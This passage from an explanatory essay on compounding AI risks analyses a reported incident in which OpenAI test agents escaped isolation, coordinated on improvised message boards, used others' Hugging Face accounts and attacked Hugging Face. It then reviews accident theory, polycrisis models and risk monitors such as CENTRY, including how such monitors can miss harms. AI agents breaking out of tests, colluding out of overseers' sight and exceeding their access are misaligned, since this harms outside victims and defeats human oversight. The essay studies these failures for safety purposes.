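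None of these figures measures how the risk factors interact. The 47-fold difference, for example, comes only from tests in which agents could communicate. To measure the combined effect of communication and impossible tasks, OpenAI would also have to run both kinds of task with agents that can't communicate. It could do this in a simulation with fake outside systems.

### A combination of conditions or a single failure

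OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events" involving impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goal. These factors plausibly formed a chain. An agent with an impossible task had a reason to look for another route, a long run gave it time to find the message board, and there it could read what hundreds of other agents had discovered. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent would probably not have reached alone.

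The word "rare" is harder to defend. Agents had used improvised message boards since May, in both training and tests. In late May, some had used other people's Hugging Face accounts in work unrelated to the July attack. OpenAI also has an interest in presenting its accident as an outlier.

A simpler explanation is that one barrier failed. Without internet access, the agents could not have reached Hugging Face, however persistent they were and however many messages they exchanged. Any contact between supposedly isolated agents is also a clear warning sign by itself. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

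These accounts of the cause are compatible. If an attack needs a motive, a group and a way out, then all three combine to produce it, and removing any one prevents it. The accounts differ over what OpenAI should have monitored, and the evidence favours alarms on single indicators. The weather-station claim requires that no indicator crosses its own limit while danger builds up, but two single-indicator alarms went off before the attack, and staff traced both to agents misbehaving in the same kind of test.

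Reading the indicators together could still have helped staff interpret those alarms. On 27 June, a message board among test agents may have looked like a curiosity. It would have looked more serious to someone who knew about the forbidden internet access in May and knew that these agents were practising cyberattacks without the usual safeguards. That person would also have had good reason to object when the tests resumed on 7 July.

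OpenAI also says that a single alarm, the system it now uses to monitor models' reasoning, would have caught the early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved its detection of such behaviour after studying this incident, so the attack is not a fair test of the new system. OpenAI does not give the system's false alarm rate either.

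The false-alarm rate determines whether the alarm is usable. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Suppose 20,000 agents are running and the monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand. Staff could manage the 20 false alarms over several days. If the monitor wrongly flagged one in a hundred, the 200 false alarms would take up to 100 hours to check, and staff would be tempted to do what the on-call staff did in June.

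### Perrow and Reason on accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that accidents are unavoidable in systems with two properties. One is complex interaction, where parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see at the time. The other is tight coupling, where each step follows the last so quickly, and with so little slack, that people cannot intervene.

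Perrow's best-known example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open, a light on the control panel made it appear closed, and workers had left backup cooling valves shut. Each fault was small, but the operators took more than two hours to realise that the relief valve was open, and part of the reactor core melted.

The shared service at OpenAI is a good example of complex interaction. OpenAI had provided it partly so that agents could install software with less direct contact with the outside world, but agents that were supposed to be isolated came into contact with each other through it.

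Tight coupling describes only the last stage of the attack. On 11 July, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours. In less than 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to controlling parts of several systems. A committee could not have responded in time. But OpenAI had two weeks between the June alert and the break-in, and could have stopped the tests on any day in that period. Perrow's pessimism about prevention therefore doesn't apply to most of this case.

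The psychologist James Reason was more hopeful about prevention. He developed the Swiss cheese model, which Dung and Mai apply to alignment techniques, and distinguished two sources of the holes. Active failures are mistakes by people working directly with the system. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers and managers create, and they may go unnoticed for years until a mistake or an unusual event exposes them. Managers can look for latent conditions without guessing which accident will come next.

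On this account, the advice to let the June test continue was an active failure. The limited monitoring of research tests and the lack of a clear rule about who should respond when agents misbehave were latent conditions. Blaming the on-call staff would overlook these conditions, because the staff apparently had no written standard requiring them to stop the test.

In Reason's Swiss cheese model, the holes line up by accident, but these agents were searching for them. A weakness that a random fault would hit once in a century may be found within days when thousands of agents are probing for it. OpenAI now recommends several overlapping, independent controls, so that finding one hole is not enough to get through.

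### What tests of single agents leave out

Anthropic's misalignment tests and most others like them examine one agent at a time. Seven months before the attack, *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) proposed a taxonomy of risks from groups of agents. It concerns emergent behaviour, defined as behaviour of a whole system that cannot be deduced from its separate parts because it arises from their interaction. The paper also notes that the whole system may behave badly even if each part behaves well.

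An invented example shows how much sharing discoveries can help a group of agents. Suppose an attack requires three discoveries, and each agent has a 1% chance of making any one of them, independently of the others. A single agent has a one-in-a-million chance of making all three. Among 1,200 isolated agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.12%. If the agents share what they find, only one agent has to make each discovery, and the group has a more than 99.99% chance of getting all three. Tests of single agents would give the same results in both cases.

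Helpfulness can also have different effects when agents act as a group. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents through an approved tool, and it wants them to cooperate in ordinary work. On the message board, agents shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and some risked failing their own task to run an experiment for the others. A test that scored each agent only by its own result could have recorded such a run as an ordinary failure.

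Darius and colleagues use an existing classification of emergent behaviour based on feedback between a system and its parts. If the parts receive both encouraging and restraining signals, the system tends to settle. If they receive only one kind, it can become unstable, as in a nuclear chain reaction. The message board was closer to the unstable type, because each success attracted more agents, which then produced more successes.

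The agents showed some restraint, but not much. One agent asked the others whether it should email the owner of a dataset. Another objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent dropped the idea. Nobody on the board stopped the attack as a whole in a similar way.

The taxonomy also includes echo chambers, in which agents form groups around particular information and work against rival groups. The agents' shared mistake about the scorer resembles this, although there was no rival group. A false belief spread to hundreds of agents and shaped what they did for days. Someone who examined only one agent would have found an understandable misreading of a research paper.

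Overseers therefore need indicators for the group as a whole, such as how many agents are in contact, how fast that number is growing, and whether a few of them direct the rest. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Darius and colleagues don't provide thresholds for these indicators. They derive many of their risks from imagined scenarios, in areas such as electricity grids and social welfare, so their work shows what to look for but not how often it leads to harm.

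### The hindsight objection

Any accident can look like a convergence of conditions once people know how it ended. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who had been told the outcome of a historical episode judged that outcome more likely than did people who hadn't been told. Investigators also choose which conditions to list. The seven conditions in the table form 21 pairs and 35 triples, so it would be surprising if none looked ominous now.

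Neither report gives the number of earlier tests that had impossible tasks, long runs and no safeguards but did not lead to an attack. If there were hundreds, an alarm for that combination would have been nearly useless. OpenAI says some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, but only "with the benefit of hindsight".

However, people can write combination rules before the event. Suppose OpenAI had adopted this rule in April 2026: if agents practising cyberattacks without safeguards communicate by an unapproved route, the test stops until someone has found and closed the route. OpenAI could have written this rule without knowing about Hugging Face, and the rule would have stopped the test on 27 June.

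The rule might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI closed the routes it knew about on 5 and 6 July, so the rule would have allowed the tests to resume on 7 July, as they did. The agents found a new way to communicate the next day. OpenAI then had about two and a half days before the break-in, but it had no working alarm for contact between agents. The rule would have helped only if someone had also been measuring that contact.

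Contact alone would have triggered the rule just as early, so the combination gives no earlier warning, but it might reduce false alarms. OpenAI's review found that agents occasionally improvised ways to communicate during ordinary training, where stopping every such run would be expensive and the danger is usually smaller. Restricting the rule to cyberattack tests without safeguards would avoid stopping most of those runs.

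A rule about combinations can also fail if overseers check only what agents are permitted to do. Willison's 2025 rule forbids giving an agent the combination of private data, text from strangers and a way to send information out. The OpenAI agents would have passed a check of their permissions, because OpenAI had not given them a way to send information out. To catch them, an overseer would have had to apply the rule to what the agents were actually doing.

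The April rule was invented after the accident, so it would need testing on incidents its author didn't know about. OpenAI plans to define in advance which behaviour staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents. Later incidents could test those rules more fairly than this one can.

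## Social harms from AI that may accumulate into catastrophe

The conditions behind the attack on Hugging Face came together within weeks, and the agents left written records that investigators could study. Some philosophers worry that harms could also combine over many years, with AI doing moderate damage to jobs, elections, privacy and computer security until society can no longer cope with a crisis it would once have survived. No such catastrophe has happened, so the case for taking the risk seriously rests mainly on arguments and scenarios.

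### Decisive and accumulative catastrophes

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to thrive. One is a decisive catastrophe, in which a single abrupt event does the damage. The usual example is a superintelligent system, far more capable than any person, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It takes over computers, factories and power stations to make more paperclips, and kills people because they might switch it off.

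In an accumulative catastrophe, many AI systems cause separate, limited disruptions, and each disruption leaves society a little less able to recover from the next. Eventually, a modest shock is enough to cause an irreversible collapse, even though no single system was powerful enough to cause it alone. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which minor emissions add up to a major total. She expects partial recoveries along the way, so a few good years would not show that the danger had passed.

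A modest shock could be enough. Suppose a government has ten emergency teams. Cyberattacks keep three of them busy, unrest over unemployment another three, and disinformation three more. Then a flood requires two teams, which the government could normally spare, but only one is free. This example assumes that the harms simply add up, and that people suffer only once the harms require more teams than the government has.

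Someone who watched each problem separately would have seen only three of the ten teams busy and no cause for alarm. Tracking just the number of free teams would have revealed the danger in advance, so a single indicator is enough if it measures the right thing. But real governments have no common unit for the strain that cyberattacks, unemployment and disinformation put on them.

### The "perfect storm" scenario

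Kasirzadeh uses a story set in 2040 to illustrate how social harms from AI could accumulate. She calls it "the perfect storm MISTER", after manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In the story, fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals have turned insecure household devices into networks for attacking power grids, and small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. People censor themselves because they assume someone is watching. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Kasirzadeh invented these figures for the story, and they are not forecasts.

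The table follows the collapse from there.

| Event | Why it happens or gets worse |
|---|---|
| A cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents | Attacks have grown more sophisticated for years |
| Financial markets collapse | Manipulation with AI had already made them unstable |
| Protests and riots spread | People face economic losses and failing services |
| Governments struggle to restore order | Earlier disinformation has divided people and destroyed trust |
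| Hospitals and communication networks fail | Small errors in AI systems become serious in the turmoil |
| Regional conflicts grow into wars | Governments are too busy at home to respond together |

Some of these links are more convincing than others. A long blackout would certainly disrupt hospitals and communications, because both need electricity. It is much less clear that riots and failing services would lead to wars between countries. Even if each of the five steps after the cyberattack had a 50% chance of following from the one before, the chance of all five happening would be only about 3%. This is not an estimate of the overall risk, because the real chances are unknown and other sequences could also end badly.

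The story is also a poor example of danger that builds up while every indicator looks acceptable. Any measure of unemployment would show a serious problem if 40% of jobs were lost. A simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents would also be a disaster even without the earlier harms. Showing that those harms matter would require comparing the same attack in a healthy society and in a weakened one. Kasirzadeh offers the story only as an illustration and suggests that researchers use simulations to test and refine the hypothesis.

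### Bales's polycrisis model

A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) divides the threat model into three claims. The first is that AI will cause several distinct harms. The second is that these harms together will be much worse than the sum of their separate effects, a positive interaction like that between smoking and asbestos. The third is that the total harm will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe.

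Bales assumes that AI will become much more capable and play a central role in the economy. He also assumes that no single government or company dominates the world, that change is slow enough for people to engage with it, and that AI agents don't pursue their goals without limit, as in the thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into paperclips.

Bales discusses seven harms. Four come from deliberate misuse: cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation and weapons, especially biological ones. The others are accidents, lower wages or unemployment, and the concentration of wealth and power. Past harms of these kinds have often been serious but limited. The WannaCry cyberattack, for instance, cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Bales's argument therefore depends heavily on the second claim.

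Some of the possible interactions between these harms are easy to imagine. For example, hackers might steal the knowledge required to make a weapon that AI helped to design. But Bales concentrates on a more general mechanism, in which some harms weaken society's capacity to respond and thereby make all the others worse. He describes four ways this could happen:

- Rising inequality makes more people compete for a place in the elite. Those who fail may try to overthrow it with the support of others who feel left out, and the conflict weakens the state.
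- Repeated crises use up money, staff and attention. At the peak of the Covid pandemic, British hospitals had little capacity left for anything else.
- Rich people can protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities, so those with the most power have less reason to act.
- Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what the problem is.

These effects could also form a loop. Disinformation might disrupt the economy and raise unemployment, and people who feel alienated by this might become more susceptible to disinformation. If each round adds a fraction f of the previous round's harm, the total is the first round's harm divided by 1 − f if f is below 1, and grows without limit if f is 1 or more. Bales does not estimate f from data, so the loop could be anything from trivial to disastrous.

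He then describes three routes from a polycrisis to an existential catastrophe. In the first, a few people or countries gain most of the benefits of AI and use surveillance and autonomous weapons to stay in power indefinitely. In the second, companies and governments hand over more and more decisions to AI because those that don't will fall behind. The AI systems then pursue measurable targets, such as economic growth, at the expense of human wellbeing, and people can no longer take back control. In the third, AI systems that seek power take over, which would be easier if they already ran much of society and people were too divided to resist.

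Any of these would count as existential only if the damage also lasted. A terrible few decades followed by recovery would not be enough. The combination matters only if no single harm would have caused the catastrophe anyway. Bales's third claim doesn't strictly require this, although most of his discussion concerns cases where it is true.

Bales calls the three routes speculative and doesn't think he has shown that such a catastrophe is more likely than not. He argues only that it is plausible enough to deserve further study. He also leaves out most of AI's possible benefits, such as better defences against cyberattacks, to concentrate on how things could go wrong.

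### From a power cut to a military mistake

Other chains could begin inside the companies that develop AI. Competition may push a company to spend less on information security, which makes a model easier to steal, and the thief may then use it for an attack. Competition can also rush researchers, who may then mistake a more capable model for a safer one. That mistake speeds up the race and leaves less time to learn how to control the next model.

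Policy experts have traditionally studied dangerous technologies in isolation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Convergence*. The institute funded a broader study, the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which drew on workshops with more than 300 people. The study covers how AI affects biological, nuclear, cyber and military risks, and treats interactions between AI tools and the institutions that use them as the main source of danger.

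One of the federation's examples begins with a cyberattack on energy infrastructure. Armed forces increasingly run AI systems in commercial data centres, which need reliable power and fast connections. If the power fails, military and civilian users may have to compete for the remaining computing capacity, and it is not always clear who has priority. Systems that analyse surveillance data or advise commanders then become slow or unavailable, and staff who rely on them may be out of practice at doing the work themselves. In a tense moment, commanders might mistake the technical failure for a deliberate act by an enemy, especially if someone is spreading false information about the attack.

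This chain is easier to examine than the perfect storm because engineers can test parts of it in advance. The chain stops if the data centre's backup power outlasts the outage, or if a second data centre takes over. An inspector can check how many hours the stored fuel would last and whether the switch to the second site works in a drill. But if both sites depend on the same grid, they may fail together, and inspecting each site separately could miss that risk.

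To organise such examples, the Federation of American Scientists uses a common formula from security policy: risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. As in the tornado score, a zero in any factor makes the risk zero. Halving all three factors would cut the risk to an eighth, but only if they don't affect one another. In practice, attackers adapt, so if a government protects its data centres better, they may attack the substations instead. The federation therefore treats the formula as a rough guide, not a literal equation.

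### Objections and replies

Interactions between harms can also reduce the total harm, just as some combinations of weather events have milder effects. Bales gives the example of a dramatic AI accident that leads to careful regulation, which prevents other harms. The perfect storm scenario omits a similar effect, since a blackout on three continents would also shut down many of the AI systems that trade shares and spread fake videos, although the distrust in the story builds up before the blackout.

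Bales answers that he is interested in cases where things go badly wrong, and he expects harmful interactions to dominate in those cases. This is a reasonable way to explore a danger, but it can't show how likely the danger is, because he selected the cases for their bad outcomes.

Societies also adapt. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. Electric power hardly showed up in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners first had to redesign their factories around it. They also point out that many people can use a technology without using it much. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are now two years old, but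 the distinction still matters for measuring AI's effects.

Slow adoption is a better argument against a sudden catastrophe than against an accumulative one, which is slow by definition. The ability to adapt is more relevant to the accumulative kind. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading seems to have played a part. The crash led to new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far too fast.

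Bales's four mechanisms suggest, in reply, that the harms may weaken the institutions that have to adapt. The Flash Crash was brief, and functioning regulators were able to learn from it. A crisis that left regulators without money or public support might not lead to such reform. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether AI weakens institutions faster than they can learn, which neither side has measured.

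The Covid pandemic partly supports both sides. Kasirzadeh cites it to answer the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She argues that the modern world is far more connected, so a crisis in one region can quickly disrupt trade and daily life everywhere. But although the pandemic did more than $10 trillion of economic damage, according to the Federation of American Scientists, civilisation did not collapse.

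A model with enough links can explain almost any outcome, and the five harms in Kasirzadeh's acronym can form 320 chains of two or more, counting different orders separately. Bales's model is also flexible, because both unrest that weakens governments and surveillance that strengthens them can contribute to catastrophe. He explains that AI might weaken some states and strengthen others, or do first one and then the other. This is possible, but then neither a weaker nor a stronger state would count as evidence against the model.

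Kasirzadeh considers the complexity an advantage because it is closer to reality than the paperclip story and helps identify what people should monitor. This is a reason to monitor these chains, but it doesn't show that anyone could. A more practical answer is to test one link at a time and say in advance what result would count against it. There is already some evidence on the link between disinformation and election results. Bales notes that disinformation campaigns have plausibly had little effect so far, though he thinks this could change as AI improves.

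Even when the harm is plain, it may be hard to attribute to AI. If unemployment rises after companies adopt AI, the cause could instead be a recession. Researchers can compare industries that adopted AI earlier and later, but the early adopters may differ in other ways. Some decisions don't depend on the cause. A hospital needs spare beds whether its patients are victims of an AI-assisted attack or an ordinary flu epidemic. But a government considering restrictions on AI needs to know whether AI is responsible, because restrictions won't help if something else caused the harm.

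This is one reason to invest in resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it. A stock market circuit breaker, for example, can halt trading even if nobody knows which combination of trades caused the crash. Narayanan and Kapoor want resilience to be the overarching approach to catastrophic risks from AI. They oppose drastic measures against superintelligence because they think such measures would do much more harm than good if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

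Their view and Bales's could both be right, because they describe what they consider the median outcome, while he explores an unusually bad one. They also expect AI to have some of the same drawbacks as earlier technologies, such as inequality, which is one of Bales's seven harms. But resilience has limits in his model, because repeated crises use up the spare capacity it depends on. The Federation of American Scientists also recommends resilience, but warns against using it as an excuse to neglect risks that governments could prevent.

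### Data for three of the links

For accumulative risks, Kasirzadeh proposes a network of oversight bodies that each monitor one sector and share their data, much as financial regulators do. She leaves the critical thresholds for others to determine. Some of the data already exist, and the table lists an American data series for each of three links from these models.

| Link | Data series | Frequency | Delay | Main flaw |
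|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality leads to unrest and weakens the state | The Federal Reserve's Distributional Financial Accounts, which show how much wealth each group holds | Quarterly | About three months | They rely on a household survey that takes place every three years, so the figures in between are partly estimates |
| Disinformation destroys trust | Gallup's Confidence in Institutions poll | Yearly | A few weeks | It doesn't show whether the distrust is deserved or what caused it |
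| Cyberattacks cause blackouts | The Energy Information Administration's list of major electricity disturbances | Monthly | About two months | It covers only large incidents and doesn't show whether attackers used AI |

Each series measures either a cause or its possible effect, but not both. The wealth figures don't show whether inequality leads to unrest, and the Gallup poll doesn't record how much disinformation people have seen. The Federation of American Scientists describes AI's effects on public information as diffuse and difficult to measure, so a good series on exposure to disinformation may be hard to create.

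Estimating a link from yearly data also takes a long time. With ten years of readings, the correlation between two series has to be above 0.63 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Two series that are both rising will often correlate that strongly even if they are unconnected. Ten readings are also far too few to detect signs of an approaching tipping point.

The blackout data have the opposite problem, because a blackout can spread within minutes and the list appears about two months later. The list is no use as a warning, but it could help establish how often cyberattacks cause outages. Storms and other ordinary causes account for most large outages, so a change in that rate might take years to show.

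Nobody seems to publish regular figures for several of the other links, such as whether rich people's ability to protect themselves makes governments slower to act, or how much distrust delays recovery from a disaster. Countries count their hospital beds and reserve power stations, but don't measure how many crises their officials could handle at once. Armed forces may know how often power cuts disrupt their AI systems, but they have good reasons to keep that secret.

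Studying ordinary emergencies could fill some of these gaps. Power companies know how long each district was without electricity after a storm, and researchers could compare those times with local surveys of trust, adjusting for income and damage. If distrustful districts recovered as quickly as the others, that would be evidence against one link in the perfect storm scenario, the claim that distrust slows recovery.

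## Proposed monitors for AI risk

Figures on social harms arrive quarterly or yearly, but a single AI system can produce thousands of records a day. Researchers have proposed several ways to combine such records with test results and expert judgement into an estimate of risk that someone could act on. One of the most ambitious, CENTRY, is meant to identify the dangerous part of a system from the system's behaviour alone.

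### CENTRY

*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes a monitor that records only what a system receives and how it responds. From this record, the monitor estimates three risks that nobody can observe directly: those from the system's data, hardware and model. Risk here means expected harm, so an outcome counts for more if it is more likely or more harmful.

The monitor keeps a probability distribution for each risk and another for the current exchange with the user. The risk estimates change slowly and the exchange estimate changes quickly, which should stop one odd conversation from looking like a lasting fault. An analyst sets the starting values before deployment, for example by assigning a higher risk to data of doubtful origin.

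After that, the monitor repeats a cycle that Banerjee and Raju call surprise, explain, learn and predict. In their example, an assistant answers clinicians' questions about medicines, and a clinician asks about taking two drugs together. The monitor predicts a 96% chance of a cautious reply, such as one that cites a source or suggests a review, and a 4% chance of a confident reply without such caution. The assistant then replies that no special review is needed.

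Surprise is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the monitor gave to what happened. Here it is −ln(0.04), or about 3.2, which is above the example's limit of 2.5, so the monitor flags the exchange for investigation. A high value doesn't prove danger, because an unexpected reply may be harmless. Harmful replies may also be routine, so the monitor goes on to the explanation step after every exchange.

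In that step, the monitor estimates how likely each component is to be in a risky state. In the example, the estimates are 97.7% for the data, 1.1% for the hardware and 3.6% for the model. The monitor then uses the exchange to update its representation of the system and its rules for intervening, and predicts what will happen next.

Each component has a risk budget, the most risk the organisation will accept from it. In the example, the corresponding limits are 30% for the data and 20% each for the hardware and the model. If the figure for the data is between 30% and 90%, the monitor switches off a data source of doubtful origin. Above 90%, it also requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant can give a confident answer. The figure in the example is 97.7%, so the monitor takes both steps, which it predicts will lower the figure to about 2%.

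There is no evidence yet that this would happen in practice. Banerjee and Raju chose the numbers to illustrate the method, and they acknowledge they have not validated CENTRY experimentally on large AI systems or benchmark data. They suggest a good test, which is to damage one component on purpose and see whether its rating rises while the other two stay steady.

### Interactions between CENTRY's components

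CENTRY's basic equation is

R ≈ R(D) + R(H) + R(M)

where R is the total risk and the other terms are the shares from data, hardware and model. Banerjee and Raju don't claim that the three are independent. They use the equation to divide up the risk, and any harm from an interaction goes into the three shares in whatever way the user has calibrated the ratings.

Whether CENTRY would detect a compound hazard depends on how its ratings are calibrated. Suppose each component has a budget of 10 units of expected harm. Unreliable data alone causes 4 units and an overconfident model alone causes 4, but together they cause 40, so the interaction adds 32. If the calibration splits those 32 units equally between data and model, both shares rise to 20, which is over budget, and both alarms go off. If it assigns them all to the model, only the model's alarm goes off, although replacing the data would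 remove 36 of the 40 units. If the analyst calibrated the ratings on cases with one fault at a time, both shares may stay at 4 and neither alarm would go off.

CENTRY could detect a dangerous combination if it had learned from examples of that combination, but its ratings would not show that the combination was the cause. Banerjee and Raju leave explicit interaction terms to future work.

A second problem is that the rule for intervening on each component uses only that component's rating. Banerjee and Raju chose this design to make decisions easier to interpret, but it means that CENTRY assesses the evidence jointly and then acts on single indicators. Suppose the ratings are 29% for the data and 19% each for the hardware and the model. All three are within their limits, so the monitor does nothing. Yet if the three are independent, the chance that at least one component is in a risky state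 is 1 − 0.71 × 0.81 × 0.81, or about 53%.

The total budget doesn't help because it is the sum of the three separate budgets, so the shares together can't exceed it unless at least one share exceeds its own budget. A rule based on the 53% would be easy to add.

### What CENTRY's guarantees assume

Banerjee and Raju prove 28 theorems about CENTRY, all under stated assumptions. The main safety guarantee concerns the chance that every component stays within its budget for a given number of steps. It holds if the monitor's estimates of that chance are accurate within a known margin and if some available intervention can always keep the risk low enough.

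These conditions are hard to meet. In the simplest version, the user divides the permitted chance of failure equally among all components and steps. To keep the chance of failure over 100 steps to 5%, each of the three components can have at most a 0.05 / 300, or one in 6,000, chance of exceeding its budget at any one step. Confirming such a low rate from experience would take about 18,000 independent trials without a failure, and would require another way to measure the true risk in each trial.

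The guarantee for total risk is that the total will probably stay below the budget plus an extra term for interactions, which is the largest amount by which the true total can exceed the sum of the shares. In the example with 32 units of unnoticed interaction, the budget is 30, so the guarantee would allow a total of up to 62.

Another theorem puts an upper limit on the average delay before CENTRY detects a lasting change in a component. It assumes that the monitor is given the size of the change and uses that information from the moment the change begins. This may be reasonable in a simulation, but an operator who needs the alarm is unlikely to have that information about a real fault.

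### Bayesian networks for AI-enabled cyberattacks

Analysts can also start from a particular harm and work out the steps that lead to it. They can draw these steps as a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects that gives the probabilities of each variable's values for every combination of its direct causes. The network can therefore represent interactions between causes directly. For example, the four invented leak rates for agents with and without private data and strangers' text could be the entries for one variable in the network.

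*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends these networks for setting limits on cyber risk. It criticizes many current thresholds for relying only on capability benchmarks or narrow scenarios. A network can also include evidence about what attackers do, such as Anthropic's finding in November 2025 that AI had carried out 80–90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign. Analysts can revise the probabilities as more evidence arrives.

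*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine risk models. Each uses an AI system's scores on tests of hacking ability to estimate four factors: the number of attackers, how many attacks each attempts in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage if it does. Together these give the expected damage per year. The chance of success depends on a series of steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

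One of the nine scenarios is ransomware, in which criminals typically lock a victim's files and demand payment. The table shows the steps from better hacking scores to damage. Its structure comes from Murray and colleagues, but the figures and the number of steps are invented.

| Quantity | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 |
| Attacks per group per year | 20 | 24 |
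| Chance of completing each of five steps | 55% | 65% |
| Chance that the whole attack succeeds | 5.0% | 11.6% |
| Damage per successful attack | $1.0 million | $1.2 million |
| Expected damage per year | $101 million | $401 million |

No input rises by more than 20%, but the expected damage roughly quadruples. More than half of that increase comes from the five steps, because a small improvement at each one more than doubles the chance of completing them all. A monitor that allowed each input to rise by 25% would not raise an alarm, but one that limited expected damage to $200 million would.

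The accuracy of the result depends on the accuracy of the probabilities. Murray and colleagues estimated the risk without AI from case studies and data on past attacks, and an expert reviewed each model. Little comparable data exists on how much AI helps attackers, so they asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate its effect in one scenario. In this Delphi study, the experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. To produce more estimates, Murray and colleagues had language models play the part of experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

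The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. This is partly unavoidable, since a probability can't exceed 100% but the number of attackers has no fixed limit. Disagreement also grew with the difficulty of the test the AI was assumed to have passed, so the estimates were least certain for the most capable models.

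These disagreements compound when the quantities are multiplied together. If the highest estimate for each of the three quantities were three times the lowest, estimates of total damage could differ by a factor of 27, even if everyone agreed on the chance of success. Murray and colleagues represent this uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random values from each expert's range and calculating the damage, which produces a range of possible damage rather than a single figure.

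The language models often gave lower estimates of AI's effect on the quantities than the human experts did, and they were more certain, especially about highly capable AI. Their confidence is weak evidence of accuracy, because language models tend to make the same errors.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the modeled risk was higher with the best AI systems of the time, but Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. For now, the networks are more useful for finding which estimate experts disagree about. If two experts disagree only about the number of attackers, they can investigate that next.

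A network also leaves out any pathway nobody has thought to include. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps the steps from hazard to harm for six kinds of catastrophe, without assigning probabilities. It distinguishes fairly direct pathways, such as the misuse of a model to make a biological weapon, from those with feedback loops and cascading failures.

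Feedback is awkward to represent in a Bayesian network because the arrows can't form a loop. To model Bales's loop between disinformation and unemployment, an analyst would need separate variables for each year and a probability for every link between them. For risks that involve feedback, Chin suggests methods from safety engineering that look for dangerous interactions between parts, including parts that work as intended.

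### Prediction-powered risk monitoring

Benchmark scores change only when someone tests a model, so the cyber models suit release decisions better than daily monitoring. To monitor a model in use, a company needs to know how often the model makes mistakes. Paying people to check every answer is expensive, and an AI judge costs much less but also makes mistakes.

Prediction-powered methods use a small number of human checks to correct the judge. The basic estimate is

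error rate = judge's rate on unchecked answers + (people's rate − judge's rate on checked answers)

Suppose the judge marks 6% of 10,000 answers as wrong. People check another 100 random answers and find 10 wrong, while the judge marks 7 of those 100 as wrong. The judge's rate is 3 points too low on the checked answers, so the corrected estimate is 6 + 3 = 9%. This estimate is right on average even if the judge is poor, though a good judge makes it more precise. *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025) warns that relying on predicted labels without such a correction would lead to invalid conclusions.

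In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) use this estimate to trigger an alarm. They calculate a lower bound for the average error rate since deployment and an upper bound for the rate before it. The alarm goes off when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a set tolerance.

The bounds account for the monitor checking them at every step, so the user sets the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitor runs. Zhang and colleagues usually allowed 25%. By comparison, a monitor with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm at each step would almost certainly raise at least one within 1,000 steps.

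Tests of the method used models whose work became harder over time. At each step, the monitor received one example with its true label and 15 unlabeled examples. The table gives the approximate step of each event.

| Test | Average error passes the limit | Alarm using both kinds of data | Alarm using true labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying increasingly noisy images | 600 | 760 | 800 |
| Answering harder questions | 280 | 500 | 530 |

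The extra data shortened the delay by only 20% in the first test and 12% in the second, and the delays were still long. A monitor that used no true labels raised no alarm in the image test. In the question-answering test, a better judge led to earlier alarms, at about step 450 on average with GPT-4.1 and step 509 with a small open model. False alarms in that test stayed below the 15% target.

Averaging over the whole period since deployment makes the monitor slow to react after a long good record. Suppose a model makes errors in 5% of tasks for 1,000 steps and then in 25%. The average takes another 333 steps just to reach 10%. The cumulative sums that engineers use in chemical plants react faster, because a long good record doesn't offset later errors.

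This method tracks one error rate rather than a combination of indicators, but the user can decide what counts as an error. For example, a company could count a task as an error only if an agent exceeded its permissions and also failed to report it. The limit on false alarms would still apply. But if such errors occurred in one task in 500, a person who checked one task per step would find one only about once every 500 steps.

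### False alarms from many combinations

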